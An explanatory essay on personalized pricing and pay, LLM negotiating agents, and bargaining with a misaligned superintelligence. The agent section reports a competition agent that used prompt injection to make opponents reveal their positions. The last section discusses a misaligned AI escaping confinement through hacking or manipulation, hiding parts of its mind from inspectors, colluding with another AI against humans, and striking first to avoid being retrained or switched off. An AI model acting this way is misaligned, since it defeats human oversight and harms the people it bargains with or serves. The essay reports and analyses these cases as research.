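Uncertainty about limits can also hold prices down. CCIA argues that a store that isn't sure what a customer would pay often prices below its best guess. Suppose a seller with no costs knows only that a buyer's limit is equally likely to be anywhere between $80 and $120. The most profitable price is $80, which leaves the buyer $20 on average. If better data narrow the range to $95 to $105, the price rises to $95 and the buyer keeps an average of only $5. But a very vague estimate doesn't have this effect. If the limit is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and $200, the seller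 charges its best guess, $100, and half of buyers don't buy.

### Drivers' pay and the evidence from outside companies

A company can use the same calculation to set wages by estimating the least each worker would accept. Suppose each delivery is worth $12 to a company, and three drivers would each make one delivery for a minimum of $3, $6 and $9 respectively. The best single rate is $6, which attracts two drivers and earns the company $12. The driver who would have accepted $3 gets $3 more than that. If the company knows each driver's minimum, it pays $3, $6 and $9 and earns $18, and no driver gets more than their minimum.

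Ride and delivery platforms are well placed to learn the lowest pay each driver will accept because they make drivers many offers and can record every answer. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, says pay formulas may use a driver's phone usage and history of accepting offers, according to *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* (James, 2026). Proposers in Nowak and colleagues' simulations used records of accepted offers in the same way.

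Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company estimates each person's limit. Two drivers who compare phones may see different offers for the same trip, but one of them may simply be closer to the passenger. Large sets of trip records can show whether a platform keeps a growing share of fares, but not easily whether it pays some drivers less because they would accept less. Drivers who take low offers may also work in quieter places or at quieter times. To separate these explanations, researchers would need either randomly varied offers, as at ZipRecruiter, or a list of what goes into the formula that sets the offers.

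The same difficulty affects most of the public evidence about prices. *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026) describes a San Francisco reporter's finding that hotel booking sites charged less for the same New York rooms when the browser appeared to be in Phoenix or the Midwest. It also describes a case in which California prosecutors accused Target of showing lower prices to customers in its parking lot than to those inside the store. Target paid $5 million in 2022 to settle. Both cases involve prices that vary by location, which is much cruder than estimating one person's limit.

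The accusation against Target also resembles a small holdup, because a shopper inside the store has already made one trip and would have to make another to shop elsewhere. The New York City Council cited a whistleblower from a large ride company who said that its app charged riders more when their phone batteries were low, because they might have no other way home. If so, the company was looking for riders whose alternatives had just become worse. Many of the companies under scrutiny deny using surveillance pricing, and Smalley notes that public evidence of it is limited.

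### What the law restricts

The FTC has tried twice to find out how companies set individual prices. In July 2024 it sent orders to eight companies that sold pricing tools or advice, including the consultancies McKinsey and Accenture, and it released preliminary findings in January 2025. *FTC proposal would require retailers to be transparent about personalized pricing* (Durbin, 2026) reports that grocers, clothing companies and others used such firms to adjust online prices to shoppers' locations, browsing histories and how long they left items in their carts.

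Andrew Ferguson, the agency's next chair, closed that study. As Smalley (2026) reports in *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay*, the FTC now says it learned nothing from the study about actual pricing decisions because it had questioned only intermediaries. On October 28, 2026, it ordered nine companies that deal directly with customers to explain their formulas and the data they use within 45 days: Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Target and Walmart. The ride and delivery companies must also explain how they set individual workers' pay, which could produce much better evidence about pay than outsiders have been able to collect. The inquiry doesn't imply that any of the nine broke the law.

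Legislators have not waited for the answers. Their rules differ in what they restrict:

| Rule | Status in mid-November 2026 | What it restricts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| European and Californian privacy laws | In force | Collection and use of personal data |
| New York State's 2025 disclosure law | In force | Disclosure only |
| FTC policy statement | Proposed in August 2026 | Disclosure only |
| Bans in Maryland, Connecticut, New Jersey and Seattle | Enacted | Use of personal data to set prices |
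| New York City's ban | Passed by the city council | Use of personal data to set prices |
| New York State's ban | Passed, but unsigned by the governor | Use of personal data to set prices |

None of these rules limits how high a price can be. In the example with three buyers, if individual prices were banned, the seller would go back to charging everyone $6. The $9 buyer would gain $3 and the seller would lose $6. The $3 buyer would no longer get the product but would be no worse off, because they had been paying all that it was worth to them.

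Exemptions for discounts could weaken the bans. A seller barred from charging three different prices could set a list price of $9 and send the other two buyers personal discounts of $3 and $6, with the same result. New York City's ban exempts discounts only if they are legitimate and transparent, such as loyalty programs and reductions for students and veterans. Companies that violate the ban face fines of up to $1,000 per transaction, according to Kim (2026), in *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data*.

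Privacy laws restrict what the seller can know, but their effect on buyers is less predictable. Dubé and Misra point out that Europe's General Data Protection Regulation may require a company to get a customer's consent before personalizing their price. WilmerHale's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (2026) reports that California's attorney general is examining how the state's existing privacy law applies to personalized pricing.

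Dubé and Misra also estimated what would happen if ZipRecruiter could use only some of its data. They divided customers' answers into six groups, such as location and job benefits, and calculated prices for 62 combinations. Under every combination, customers kept between 13% and about 30% less than they would have under a single price of $327. Some restrictions helped customers, such as preventing ZipRecruiter from using their state or the job category, but others hurt them. When ZipRecruiter could use only information about benefits, customers kept almost $1 less on average than when it also knew the type of company and the number of jobs. Bergemann and colleagues' theory allows for this, since information can change which customers are grouped with those who have low limits.

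Disclosure rules give buyers more information without restricting what sellers know about them. New York State's 2025 law requires companies to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price, and European Union law has a similar requirement for online sellers. According to Baker McKenzie's *FTC proposes enforcement framework for personalized pricing* (2026), the FTC's draft would go further by requiring companies to disclose what a price was based on and what types of data they had used, if customers would otherwise expect a price that didn't depend on their data. Ferguson has said the agency lacks the authority to ban personalized pricing in all circumstances.

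The FTC's draft policy statement treats some price differences as uncontroversial, including those caused by supply and demand and those in products traditionally priced for each individual, such as insurance. But Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC proposes policy statement on personalized pricing* notes that the draft does not do the same for genuine discounts, which several proposed state laws exempt.

The FTC argues that people who assume everyone pays the same price consider this when deciding whether to compare prices. A warning that the price is personalized might therefore lead them to look elsewhere. It might also make them angrier about a high price. In the Cologne experiment, responders accepted a low offer less often when the proposer had chosen to find out how it would affect the responder. But a warning doesn't give anyone a better alternative, and it will have little effect if every airline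 on a route displays the same warning.

### What shoppers and drivers can do

Hiding personal data protects a buyer only as long as others hide theirs. Suppose each of the three buyers can prove their limit to the seller, who offers anyone who does so a price one cent below it. The $3 buyer accepts, because the product would otherwise cost more than $3. If the other two keep their limits private, the seller charges them $6, and the $9 buyer pays $3 less than their limit. But the $6 buyer gains nothing at that price, so they share their limit to save a cent. The seller then knows that the remaining buyer's limit is $9 and charges that. A law that stops the seller from using anyone's data would prevent this.

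Giving false information may be even less practical. ZipRecruiter couldn't verify its customers' answers, but Dubé and Misra doubt that many lied. A customer who misdescribed a job would have received less suitable applicants. Prices weren't public, and the formula used 133 variables, so customers also couldn't easily tell which answers would lower their price. In a supermarket that bases discounts on past purchases, shoppers would have to keep buying brands they don't like to seem more price-sensitive.

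Comparing prices is often more effective because it changes the buyer's reservation point as well as what the seller believes about it. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $9 for their usual brand and $7 for a rival one. If the buyer never looks at the rival, the usual brand can charge $9. If the buyer sees the rival's public price of $5, the rival offers them a surplus of $2, so the usual brand can charge no more than $7.

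Personalized pricing can strengthen this kind of competition. If the rival knows which brand a customer usually buys, it can offer that customer a price close to zero without cutting prices for anyone else, and the usual brand then has to come down to about $2. CCIA cites theoretical work by Mark Armstrong and John Vickers on such poaching discounts. People who don't compare prices don't benefit, though, and companies may be able to identify them. The FTC's draft specifically covers prices based on how likely a customer is to shop around.

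Waiting can also bring the price down if the seller takes delay as a sign of a low limit. Suppose a seller quotes $9 to the $9 buyer, who thinks there is an even chance that leaving the product in an online cart for a day will bring the price down to $6. Waiting is worthwhile if the buyer would pay less than $1.50 to avoid the delay. But the more $9 buyers do this, the less the delay reveals about anyone's limit, and the less reason the seller has to cut the price. People who urgently need something, such as a rider whose phone battery is nearly dead, can't use this tactic.

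Drivers deal with the same company repeatedly, so they might gain from building a record of refusals. Suppose a trip costs a driver $6 in fuel and time and the platform offers $8. Refusing ten such trips costs the driver $20. If the platform then raises its offers to $9, the driver makes up the loss after 20 trips. But the platform has no reason to raise its offers if another driver nearby will accept $8. Competition weakened responders in the Zurich experiment in the same way, and a platform can use its records of every driver's answers to choose whom to ask instead.

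Drivers who bargain together can set a minimum pay rate that doesn't depend on what the company knows about any of them. In the earlier example, a contract that required $9 for every delivery would leave the drivers with $6, $3 and $0 above their minimums. The company would keep $3 on each delivery, $9 in total, and all three deliveries would still happen. Even if the company knew that one driver would work for $3, it couldn't pay that driver less than $9. As with any joint commitment, the contract has to cover everyone who could make the deliveries.

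Shoppers could similarly boycott a company that personalizes its prices. But each would gain by accepting a private discount, and the company might be able to tell from its data who was most likely to take one.

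## AI agents that negotiate for people

A company has to estimate a shopper's limit from data, but a shopper who sends an AI agent to bargain usually tells the agent that limit, and the agent then talks directly to the other side. These agents run on large language models, which are programs that write text in reply to text, and their instructions are part of the text they reply to. Schelling's agents strengthened a bargainer because they could not depart from their instructions, whereas a language model may fail to follow its instructions or may repeat them to the other side.

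### How much a stronger agent gains

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models bargain over 50 products, including cars, electronics and homes. Both agents knew the list price, but only the seller's agent knew the cost and only the buyer's agent knew the budget. Each model bought from and sold to every model, including itself, at five budget levels, for a total of about 20,000 negotiations.

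Zhu and colleagues measured the value of a stronger agent by comparing 39 cases in which seven pairings of models all reached a deal. DeepSeek-R1 was the strong model. The table applies five of the average discounts to a car that lists for $27,000 and costs the seller $21,600, roughly the figures for a Toyota Camry in their data.

| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Average discount | Price of the car | Seller's profit |
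| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 (weak) | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | $26,190 | $4,590 |
| Qwen2.5-14B (weak) | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | $25,630 | $4,030 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | $25,350 | $3,750 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B (weak) | 11.3% | $23,960 | $2,360 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 (weak) | 17.4% | $22,320 | $720 |

A weak agent costs a seller much more than it costs a buyer. Compared with bargains between two strong agents, buyers with weak agents paid up to about 2% more, and sellers with weak agents received 9.5% less on average. These percentages are based on total payments, which expensive homes dominate. GPT-3.5 is about two years older than DeepSeek-R1, so the results reflect an unusually large gap in ability.

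Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which AI agents traded real people's belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Claude agents then posted offers and haggled in an office chat channel without consulting anyone. Four versions of the market ran at once and produced 782 deals in total. The employees carried out the 186 deals from one version, which were worth just over $4,000. In two versions, Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

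For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more than a Haiku agent when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was only $12. A broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did, with the same buyer and seller both times. Anthropic reports prices rather than shares of the surplus, so it isn't clear how much each side gained.

People with weaker agents don't seem to have noticed the disadvantage. Participants saw the results of all four versions without knowing which model had produced them. They rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06, on a scale where 4 is perfectly fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. That split could be chance, but the group was too small to rule out a real preference. People may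 also have cared more about which items they got than about a couple of dollars.

More capable models also did better in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which tested negotiation over supply-chain contracts. They realized more of the surplus and more reliably avoided contracts that were worse for them than no deal.

### When an agent gives away the limit

Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested 17 freely downloadable models on 1,435 bargains each. In one bargain, an agent represented a customer who wanted a credit from an internet provider and would accept no less than $145. The provider offered $140. The agent replied that its client would settle for $165, but would file a complaint if they couldn't agree on at least $145. The deal closed at $145, the customer's reservation point, so she was no better off than with no deal.

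The provider in this test was a fixed program that offered exactly the customer's limit once it learned what the limit was. The result therefore shows how much a company could gain by fully exploiting a leak, not how a real company would respond. Liu also ran a simple rule-based agent, which kept 70% of the available surplus when it concealed its limit and none when it added a sentence stating the limit.

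Agents revealed the limit in 2% to 80% of bargains, depending on the model. Tricks for extracting private information raised that rate by only about 1 percentage point, so agents seem to volunteer most of what they leak. In an example from *Loyal Agents* (2026), an agent requesting a moving quote mentioned "our budget of $4,200" without being asked. In another run with the same instructions, the agent left out the budget and described the move, including the third-floor access, which was more useful for preparing a quote.

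The sellers in Zhu and colleagues' study were language models rather than fixed programs, and they also exploited leaked budgets. Some buyers had a budget 20% above the list price, or $32,400 for the $27,000 car. They were instructed not to reveal it unless necessary, but many revealed it when the seller asked early in the conversation. Sellers then based their offers on the budget, even when this put them above the list price, and some buyers accepted without objecting.

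A disclosed budget doesn't always become the price. In Anthropic's market, a buyer's agent looking for a bike said it could spend up to $100. The seller's agent asked for $75, and they settled on $65. Every participant started with $100, so the figure revealed little about how much the buyer valued the bike.

### Knowing the limit without profiting from it

Current agents may also fail to exploit a limit they know. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models bargain over groceries and other cheap goods, 320 times each, with the same model on both sides. Bargaining lasted up to six rounds, and in each round both agents named a price and sent a message. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint between the two. The researchers varied which agents knew the other side's exact reservation point and which knew only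 a range for it.

| Model | Buyer's share: both know | Only the seller knows | Only the buyer knows | Neither knows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 70% | 32% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 69% | 35% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 66% | 37% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 59% | 33% | 44% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 58% | 35% | 40% |

The better-informed agent got less than half of the surplus in every case. Miceli-Barone and colleagues observed that it conceded toward the other agent's ambitious opening price.

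An agent that knows the other side's limit can still get the smaller share of the surplus. Suppose a seller would take $1.65 for a bag of rice and a buyer would pay $2.55. The seller knows both figures and opens at $2.55, the most this buyer could accept. The buyer knows only that the seller's minimum is between $1.20 and $2.10, and opens at $1.20. If they settle at the midpoint, the price is about $1.88, and the buyer gets 75% of the surplus. An informed agent that never asks for more than the other side could accept makes a weaker opening demand than an uninformed one. The informed agent also couldn't make a single final offer, as the proposer in an ultimatum game can.

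Agents had similar trouble using other kinds of information. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate ten terms of a car sale, such as price, color and delivery date. They ran 100 negotiations under each of four information conditions. When only the seller's agent received a ranked list of the other side's priorities, the buyer did better and the seller did worse than when neither agent had such a list. The seller's agent identified the buyer's priorities correctly but often accommodated them without getting enough in return. Final terms depended much more on the first price either side proposed than on what the two sides valued.

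This weakness may not last. Companies have released stronger models since these experiments, and Cosentino and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which models did exploit private information when bargaining over price alone. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained agents to maximize profit, the agents got better deals but became less honest.

### Reading the limit from the bargaining

An agent can reveal its limit without stating it. Suppose a seller always closes half the gap between its asking price and its lowest price. If it asks for $100, then $90, then $85, its lowest price is $80. A buyer who recognizes the pattern can offer $80 and refuse to go higher. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) warns that response times and the number of rounds can also reveal a limit, and proposes randomizing an agent's behavior to hide it. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) tests the ability to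 infer a limit. Its instructions tell a buyer's agent to work out the seller's limit from price movements and language, and never to reveal its own.

The other side can also force an agent to reveal its bargaining position. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, invited 253 people to write instructions for negotiating agents. All of them ran on GPT-4o-mini, so differences in their results came from the instructions. The agents held about 120,000 negotiations over a chair, a lease and a job. The one that claimed the most value used prompt injection, which means hiding commands in a message for the other model to follow. These commands made opponents reveal their positions. The agent then asked "how am I supposed to do that?" if an opponent proposed worse terms than the opponent had revealed.

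In most of these experiments, the limit was a number in the agent's instructions. Discovering that number is much easier than predicting a person's acceptance threshold, which may differ from the limit the person gives an agent. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) suggests that agents are far from making such predictions reliably. After a five-minute chat about what someone liked to read, an agent working for that person could tell which of two books they would rank higher 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The experiments therefore show how much skill and leaked information help an agent, but not what would happen if an agent could predict a person's threshold almost perfectly.

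### Defenses and the deals they cost

Telling an agent to keep a secret helps only a little. In *MAGPIE* (2025), a test of privacy in conversations between several agents, explicit instructions lowered the share of private information leaked by 4.1 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 5.4 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Agents that guard secrets more strictly tend to be less useful. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested 13 models on tasks such as selling a used car without revealing the owner's $12,000 minimum. Nine models leaked secrets in 12% of conversations and failed to carry out legitimate requests in 14%. Three others leaked secrets in 3% but failed to carry out legitimate requests in 67%, for example by refusing to summarize the owner's own notes. Li and Shi wrote seven rules to make agents more loyal and trained smaller models to follow the rules. Both methods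 reduced one kind of failure but increased the other.

When Liu gave Li and Shi's rules to the model Qwen3.5-9B, it broke fewer duties to the people it represented, but the share of bargains that ended in a deal fell from 59% to 26%.

Ordinary software that enforces a fixed limit can keep an agent from agreeing to terms beyond it. As a buyer, the small model Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget in almost 12% of Zhu and colleagues' bargains. In Liu's test, a software check on binding steps stopped nearly all unauthorized agreements by the one model that used it. But the check didn't read messages, so the agent could still reveal its limit. Such a check would stop the internet customer's agent from accepting $140, but not from telling the provider that she would take $145.

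It might be safer not to tell the agent the true limit. Liu's agents could accept offers above a certain amount on their own and had to ask about anything between that amount and the limit. If the customer had told her agent only that it could accept $160 and must ask about anything lower, the agent could not have revealed her $145 limit. But she would have had to answer its questions in time or risk losing a deal at $150.

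Bargaining hard is a poor defense on its own. Liu tested a program that never lowered its demand, even though it was asking for more than its opponents could ever accept, and they walked away in 97% of bargains. In Vaccaro and colleagues' competition, agents with more assertive instructions claimed more per deal, while those with warmer instructions claimed less per deal but reached more deals. In Anthropic's market, instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices after Anthropic accounted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices.

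*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two proposals to reduce inequality between agents: a basic service for everyone, and credentials that let agents deal only with others of similar ability. Matching agents would reduce the losses caused by a gap in skill, but a shopper whose only nearby store uses a stronger agent may have nobody else to deal with. Matching also wouldn't stop either agent from revealing its limit. Equally trained agents can still bargain badly. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained buyers and sellers together to maximize profit, the agents became more aggressive, sellers came out ahead, and the two sides gained less in total than untrained agents had.

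## Humans bargaining with a misaligned superintelligence

The AI agents in those experiments often knew the other side's limit and failed to profit from it. A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, would be less likely to make that mistake. A misaligned one, whose goals differed from what people want, might know the least people would accept for their work, land or consent, while they understood very little about it. Nobody has seen such a bargain, so the evidence consists of models, analogies and arguments.

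### What limits the human share

However well humans bargain, the AI won't give up more for their cooperation than it would by using its best alternative, which might be to use force, replace people with machines or deal with another group of humans. People gain from a deal only to the extent that it is better than their fallback, or reservation point.

Suppose human cooperation is worth 100 to the AI. The AI could get the same benefit without consent but would lose 30 in the process, leaving it with 70 and humans with 5. Those payoffs total 75, so a deal creates a surplus of 25.

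Suppose humans' fallback is worth 5 to them, and doing without their consent would cost the AI 30. If the AI knows they will accept 5, it pays 5. If it believes they will refuse anything below 15, it pays 15, because that is still less than 30. But if they demand 40, the AI acts without their consent, and they get only their fallback. If the cost of replacing humans later drops to 8, no commitment can get them more than 8, and people who still insist on 15 get 5.

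The AI may also be able to worsen the humans' fallback, for example by buying up farmland or disabling power plants. If it lowers the fallback from 5 to 1, humans without a commitment accept 1. Those committed to refusing less than 15 can still get 15, but they would now lose 14 instead of 10 if the deal failed, so more of them will want to give in.

Humans also have to guess the most the AI would concede. Suppose they think their cooperation is worth either 8 or 30 to it, with equal probability. A demand of 8 always succeeds, while a demand of 30 succeeds half the time and otherwise leaves them with 5, for an average of 17.5. If failure could mean extinction, though, most people would demand only 8, and an AI to which their cooperation was worth 30 would keep the other 22 as an information rent.

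### Whether decision theory earns humans a share

Some people hope a superintelligence would share with humans because of how it makes decisions. Two agents that follow the logical decision theory Yudkowsky favors can cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma if each can predict the other. Perhaps an AI that reasons this way would leave humans a few stars in return for their having built it.

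The AI safety researcher Nate Soares rejects this hope in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022). He argues that such an agent cooperates only when the other side's choice depends on its own. In Newcomb's problem, for example, a player can take one or both of two boxes. One holds $1,000, and the other holds $1 million only if a predictor expected the player to leave the $1,000 behind. The player should leave the $1,000 if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. But if somebody filled the boxes without predicting anything, the same player takes both.

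Humans who would release an AI regardless of what it would do later are like someone who fills the boxes in Newcomb's problem without predicting the player's choice. Soares imagines people who have locked an AI that wants only to make paperclips in a sealed computer, and who offer to release it in return for half of the universe it could reach. He expects that the AI would hack or manipulate its way out, or that competition between developers would force its release. But he asks whether the bargain could work if people really controlled the decision.

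Suppose the humans examine the AI and see a 50% chance that it would keep its promise to give them half the universe. Releasing it would then give them a quarter of the universe on average, which sounds better than waiting for somebody else's AI. But they would also release a treacherous AI that looked the same, and it would keep everything. The AI would therefore give up half the universe by keeping its promise and gain nothing in return.

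The more an AI promises people, the better they need to be at telling honest AIs from treacherous ones. Let h be the probability that people release an AI that would keep its promise, t the probability that they release one that would break it, and s the share of the universe it promises them. On average, the AI gets h(1 − s) if it keeps the promise and t if it breaks it, so it does better by keeping the promise only if s is less than 1 − t/h. If people release 60% of honest AIs and 40% of treacherous ones, they can get up to a third of the universe, but if they release 60% of both, they can't get any of it.

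Soares doubts that people could tell an AI that would keep the deal from one that wouldn't. The AI decides whether to keep it long after its release, when it may have changed greatly. An honest AI would want to make its mind readable, but a dishonest one could seem readable while hiding the crucial part of its mind in places nobody understood. People would also have to describe what they wanted precisely enough for the AI to deliver it. Soares thinks that anyone who could do all this could probably build an AI with the right goals instead.

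Another AI could also underbid the humans. In a commenter's example, the humans demand half the universe from an AI that wants paperclips, and will release a second AI that wants staples if the talks fail. The first AI can offer to let the talks fail if the second will later turn three-quarters of the universe into paperclips and the rest into staples. Both AIs prefer this to the humans' terms, and they could find a similar deal whatever share the humans demanded. The example requires the AIs to predict each other far better than people can predict either of them. If people could read the second AI's mind as well as the first's, they could refuse to release it too.

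### Threats and promises to the AI

People could instead threaten to run many copies of the AI and give those copies low rewards if they survive its betrayal. Soares replies that this kind of agent ignores threats people make in the hope that it will give in, since giving in would invite more of them. To influence it, people would have to carry out the punishment even if they knew in advance that the threat would fail.

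In the example with a fallback of 5, people refuse to help the AI, which is different from taking a loss to hurt it. But a predictor can apply a similar test to both. If people who say they will refuse any offer below 15 would accept 5 once they learned that the AI wouldn't offer more, the AI offers them 5.

A promise of rewards has a different problem, which is that the reward is only a small part of what the AI would give up by accepting. Suppose people promise to run copies of the AI later and give them 1% of the universe if it leaves humans half. The AI would get 51% in total by accepting, compared with 100% by taking everything.

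### The price of one star system

A smaller request should be easier to satisfy. Soares estimates that one star system is about 10⁻²⁴ of the resources an AI could reach. By the calculation above, the AI should give up that much if doing so makes its release more likely by a fraction even slightly larger than 10⁻²⁴. It seems hard for anyone to be certain enough that the AI's honesty didn't affect human decisions by even that much.

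Soares thinks a superintelligence could be that certain. Each independent clue that is twice as likely if people were looking in the wrong place halves the odds that they were looking in the right one. Eighty such clues would reduce even odds to about 10⁻²⁴, and Soares's own rough figure is 75 coin tosses' worth of evidence. The AI could scan people's brains or check whether they had ever found the hidden part of its code. A star system would be at stake, which would justify studying the question very thoroughly.

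Soares points out that the AI cares whether people would have kept this particular system locked up if it had been going to break its promise. People are probably more likely to release an aligned AI than a misaligned one, but that isn't the relevant comparison.

The required certainty leaves the AI almost no room for error in understanding the bargain. The argument also assumes that the AI values its last star system as much as its first. Soares accepts that a star would be easier to get than a galaxy, and an asteroid easier than a star. He still guesses that humans would get nothing, or at best a few kilograms of material for running computers.

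One commenter on the post agreed with Soares about large shares but thought he had failed to rule out tiny ones, between a millionth and a trillionth of the AI's resources. Another suggested that humans might survive through trade between branches of the universe, which many physicists think quantum events create. People in branches with an aligned AI could make some paperclips in exchange for a misaligned AI sparing humans in other branches.

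Soares objected that humans in the successful branches would have too many possible AIs to compensate, since some would want paperclips and others giant gold obelisks. He added that these humans would gain little by trading half of their own universe for half of another. But a third commenter valued additional resources much less once there were enough for a good life, and would take a guaranteed utopia of 100 million people over a 1% chance of having everything. Someone with those preferences would gladly give up a few stars in a rich branch in exchange for survival elsewhere. Soares said that trading some stars for many asteroids might work, but he doubted it.

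### Trade and legal rights

Other proposals assume the AI still benefits from dealing with people. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, study AIs about as capable as humans and argue that current law pushes the two sides toward conflict. A company that owns a misaligned AI has reason to switch it off or retrain it, because an AI that shares 40% of its owner's goals is worth less than a replacement that shares 80%. An AI that expects this has reason to strike first. In their model, each side does best by disabling the other, even though both would prefer peace.

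Legal penalties would add little deterrence, since the AI already expects its owner to switch it off. A promise not to attack wouldn't be credible, because nobody would be left to sue after a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein propose instead to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI might then supply a cancer cure in return for computing power. Courts can enforce deals of that size, and the prospect of many more gives both sides a reason not to attack. If trade gives the AI a payoff of 3 a year and seizing everything would give it 50 once, an AI that doesn't discount future gains prefers trade if it expects trade to last at least 17 years.

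One argument against the premise that the AI could cheaply replace what humans offer is based on comparative advantage. Even an AI that does everything better than people may gain by hiring them for the work where their disadvantage is smallest. Suppose an AI can spend an hour either producing research worth $1,000 or cleaning 100 air filters in a data center, while a person cleans one filter an hour. Hiring the person for an hour saves the AI a hundredth of an hour, enough to produce $10 worth of research, so it would pay up to $10 an hour.

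But that wage depends on the AI's time being scarce. If the AI can run another copy for $200 an hour, the copy can clean each filter for $2, so no person can charge more. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* points out that comparative advantage determines who should do which task but doesn't guarantee enough pay to live on. Horses could still pull carts after the car was invented, but there are far fewer horses now.

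*But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023) argues that an AI stops trading with people once it can rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner. Salib and Goldstein think profitable deals may remain possible for much longer than many expect, but they don't claim that legal rights would remove the danger.

### Property that AIs would not want to undermine

Guive Assadi, chief of staff at the AI company Mechanize, defends AI property rights without assuming that people remain useful workers. In the podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (AXRP, 2026), he imagines people living off land and company shares instead of working. In this scenario, AIs also own property, and they leave human property alone because seizing it would make their own less secure.

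Assadi compares humans to Alaskans, whose property is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 US states could amend the constitution to take it, but everyone else would then worry that their own property would be next and have less reason to invest. When the Bolsheviks seized most of Russia's land and factories after 1917, industrial output fell by about 80%.

The argument is against the premise that AIs would risk little by using force. Suppose AIs own 1,000 and humans own 10. Taking the 10 isn't worthwhile if it raises the AIs' own chance of losing everything by more than 1 percentage point. As AIs become richer, human property is worth less relative to what they would risk by taking it.

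The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, objected that AIs could protect everyone who still produced something and cut out everyone else. Assadi replied that an AI that is useful today will eventually become obsolete while still owning property, so it wouldn't want useless owners to lose everything. This reply assumes that AI progress continues and that older AIs can't upgrade themselves. Assadi suggested that if they could, perhaps humans could too. Filan thought AIs would be easier to upgrade, partly because engineers can inspect an AI's inner workings more easily than a human brain's.

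Assadi argues that people would keep their property because AIs would want to protect their own, so the argument depends little on human commitments. It works best with many AIs of different abilities, because the weaker ones have more to fear. A single dominant AI would have nobody to fear.

### A ruler's stake in human output

Even an AI that can take whatever it wants may prefer to leave people something to produce with. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models an AI that wants zinc and cares nothing for the humans who own it. If a government can punish theft and finds it worthwhile to do so, the AI buys the zinc. If no government can punish the AI, its behavior depends on how much it values future output.

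Suppose taking everything gets the AI 100 tons of zinc this year but only 20 in each later year, because people then have little reason to produce. A moderate tax gets it 60 tons every year. If δ is the value it puts on a ton next year relative to a ton now, it prefers the tax when δ(100 − 20) is at least 100 − 60, which means δ is at least 0.5. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough to prefer the tax, because it has no natural lifespan.

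That patience would be useless if the AI could seize the mines, replace the people with its own machines and get 70 tons a year, because seizure would then yield more than the tax every year. Thompson assumes that people remain productive because the AI has better uses for its computing power, which is another argument from comparative advantage.

If people can move to another AI's territory, the local AI has a further reason to take less, because they might leave. It loses that reason if the AIs agree not to compete.

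Thompson also considers an AI that gets only one chance to take human output. People can produce just enough for themselves until the AI pays for more in advance. This reverses the holdup problem because the investor is paid before investing. It also gives people a credible way to refuse a low offer, since the AI can't take zinc they haven't produced. If trade would be worth 50 to the AI when the zinc arrives and ignoring humans would be worth 40 now, the AI will pay if it values later benefits at least 80% as much as present ones. People then deliver because the AI would otherwise take the little they have.

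The tactic doesn't work if the AI can force people to produce. Thompson acknowledges that an AI with a long-term stake might enslave people, and would then provide food, healthcare and education only as far as these raised output. A ruler with such a stake can therefore keep people alive without giving them much of the surplus.

In Thompson's model, the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient. If the AI could replace workers cheaply, impatience might not be necessary, since even a patient AI has no reason to preserve workers it can improve on.

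### Settlements that avoid a fight

If fighting would harm both sides, both can gain by settling. Suppose humans and an AI contest resources worth 100. The AI has a 90% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 5 by fighting. War would give the AI 85 on average and humans 5, so both prefer any settlement that gives humans between 5 and 15. If only the AI can make an offer, it gives humans 5, but humans could get close to 15 if they could believably refuse anything less.

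In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein (2025) applies this kind of model to AIs with broadly human abilities. Goldstein disputes the premise that an AI with different goals will simply fight, but argues that two familiar causes of war are especially likely between humans and AIs.

One reason bargaining can fail is that people may misjudge an AI's strength, because its abilities are hard to measure and its reasoning is hard to interpret. If they think it has only a 60% chance of winning, they expect to get 35 from fighting, so they reject 15, the most it would offer. The AI could demonstrate its strength, but people might then learn how to defend themselves.

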